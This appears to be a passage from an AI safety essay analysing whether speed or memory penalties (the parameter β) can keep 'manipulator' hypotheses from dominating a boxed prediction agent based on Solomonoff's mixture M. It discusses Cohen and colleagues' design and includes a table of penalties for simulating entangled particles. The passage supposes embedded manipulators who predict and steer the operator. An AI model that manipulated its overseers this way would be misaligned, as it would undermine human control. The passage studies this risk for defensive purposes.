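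The heavier penalty makes the quantum problem much worse. The table gives the penalties in bits, assuming that a quantum machine needs N³ steps.

| Entangled particles | S_Kt, classical | S_Kt, quantum | β = 1/2, classical | β = 1/2, quantum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 1,024 | 1,000 |
| 50 | 50 | 17 | 1.1 × 10^15 | 125,000 |
| 300 | 300 | 25 | 2 × 10^90 | 27 million |

This penalty applies only once, while the evidence for a more accurate model keeps growing, so the true model eventually outweighs the others for any β above zero. But even if the exact model of 50 particles, run on a classical machine, gained 1,000 bits of evidence over the best fast model in every episode, it would need about a trillion episodes to overtake it. Until then, the agent would plan with faster approximations, and one of them might contain manipulators who predict the operator well.

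Setting β to 1 − 10^−15 reduces the penalty for 50 particles to less than two bits, but a manipulator who wastes a billion steps per episode then loses only about a millionth of a bit. A defender can reply that a program which runs the manipulators' prediction method directly would still be faster than one that simulates them, so it should get more weight. But the method may take many more bits to write down than the universe whose inhabitants would invent it, and when β is this close to 1, program length decides between the two programs.

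With a very small β, the agent is harmless but useless because it predicts little better than coin flips. We could start there and raise β gradually, but nobody has shown that any value of β makes the agent both safe and useful, or how to tell when β is about to become too high.

Even if a time penalty worked, that would be a reason to build a predictor with one, not evidence that slow hypotheses are false. Someone who accepts M's probabilities and finds that manipulators have most of the weight should expect the data to do what the manipulators want. If that seems absurd, the worry is an argument against using M as the ideal, but it doesn't follow that M's replacement should penalize time.

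In a later version of the design, Cohen and colleagues penalize memory instead, assuming that a model of the outside world as well as the room needs more memory than a model of the room alone. This also makes the quantum problem less serious. A classical computer can simulate entangled particles using only polynomial memory if it adds up the possible histories one at a time, though this takes exponential time. The evidence for the assumption is limited. Cohen and colleagues found that among programs with above-median scores on a public set of simulated tasks, those for larger environments used more memory. They describe this result as a proof of concept.
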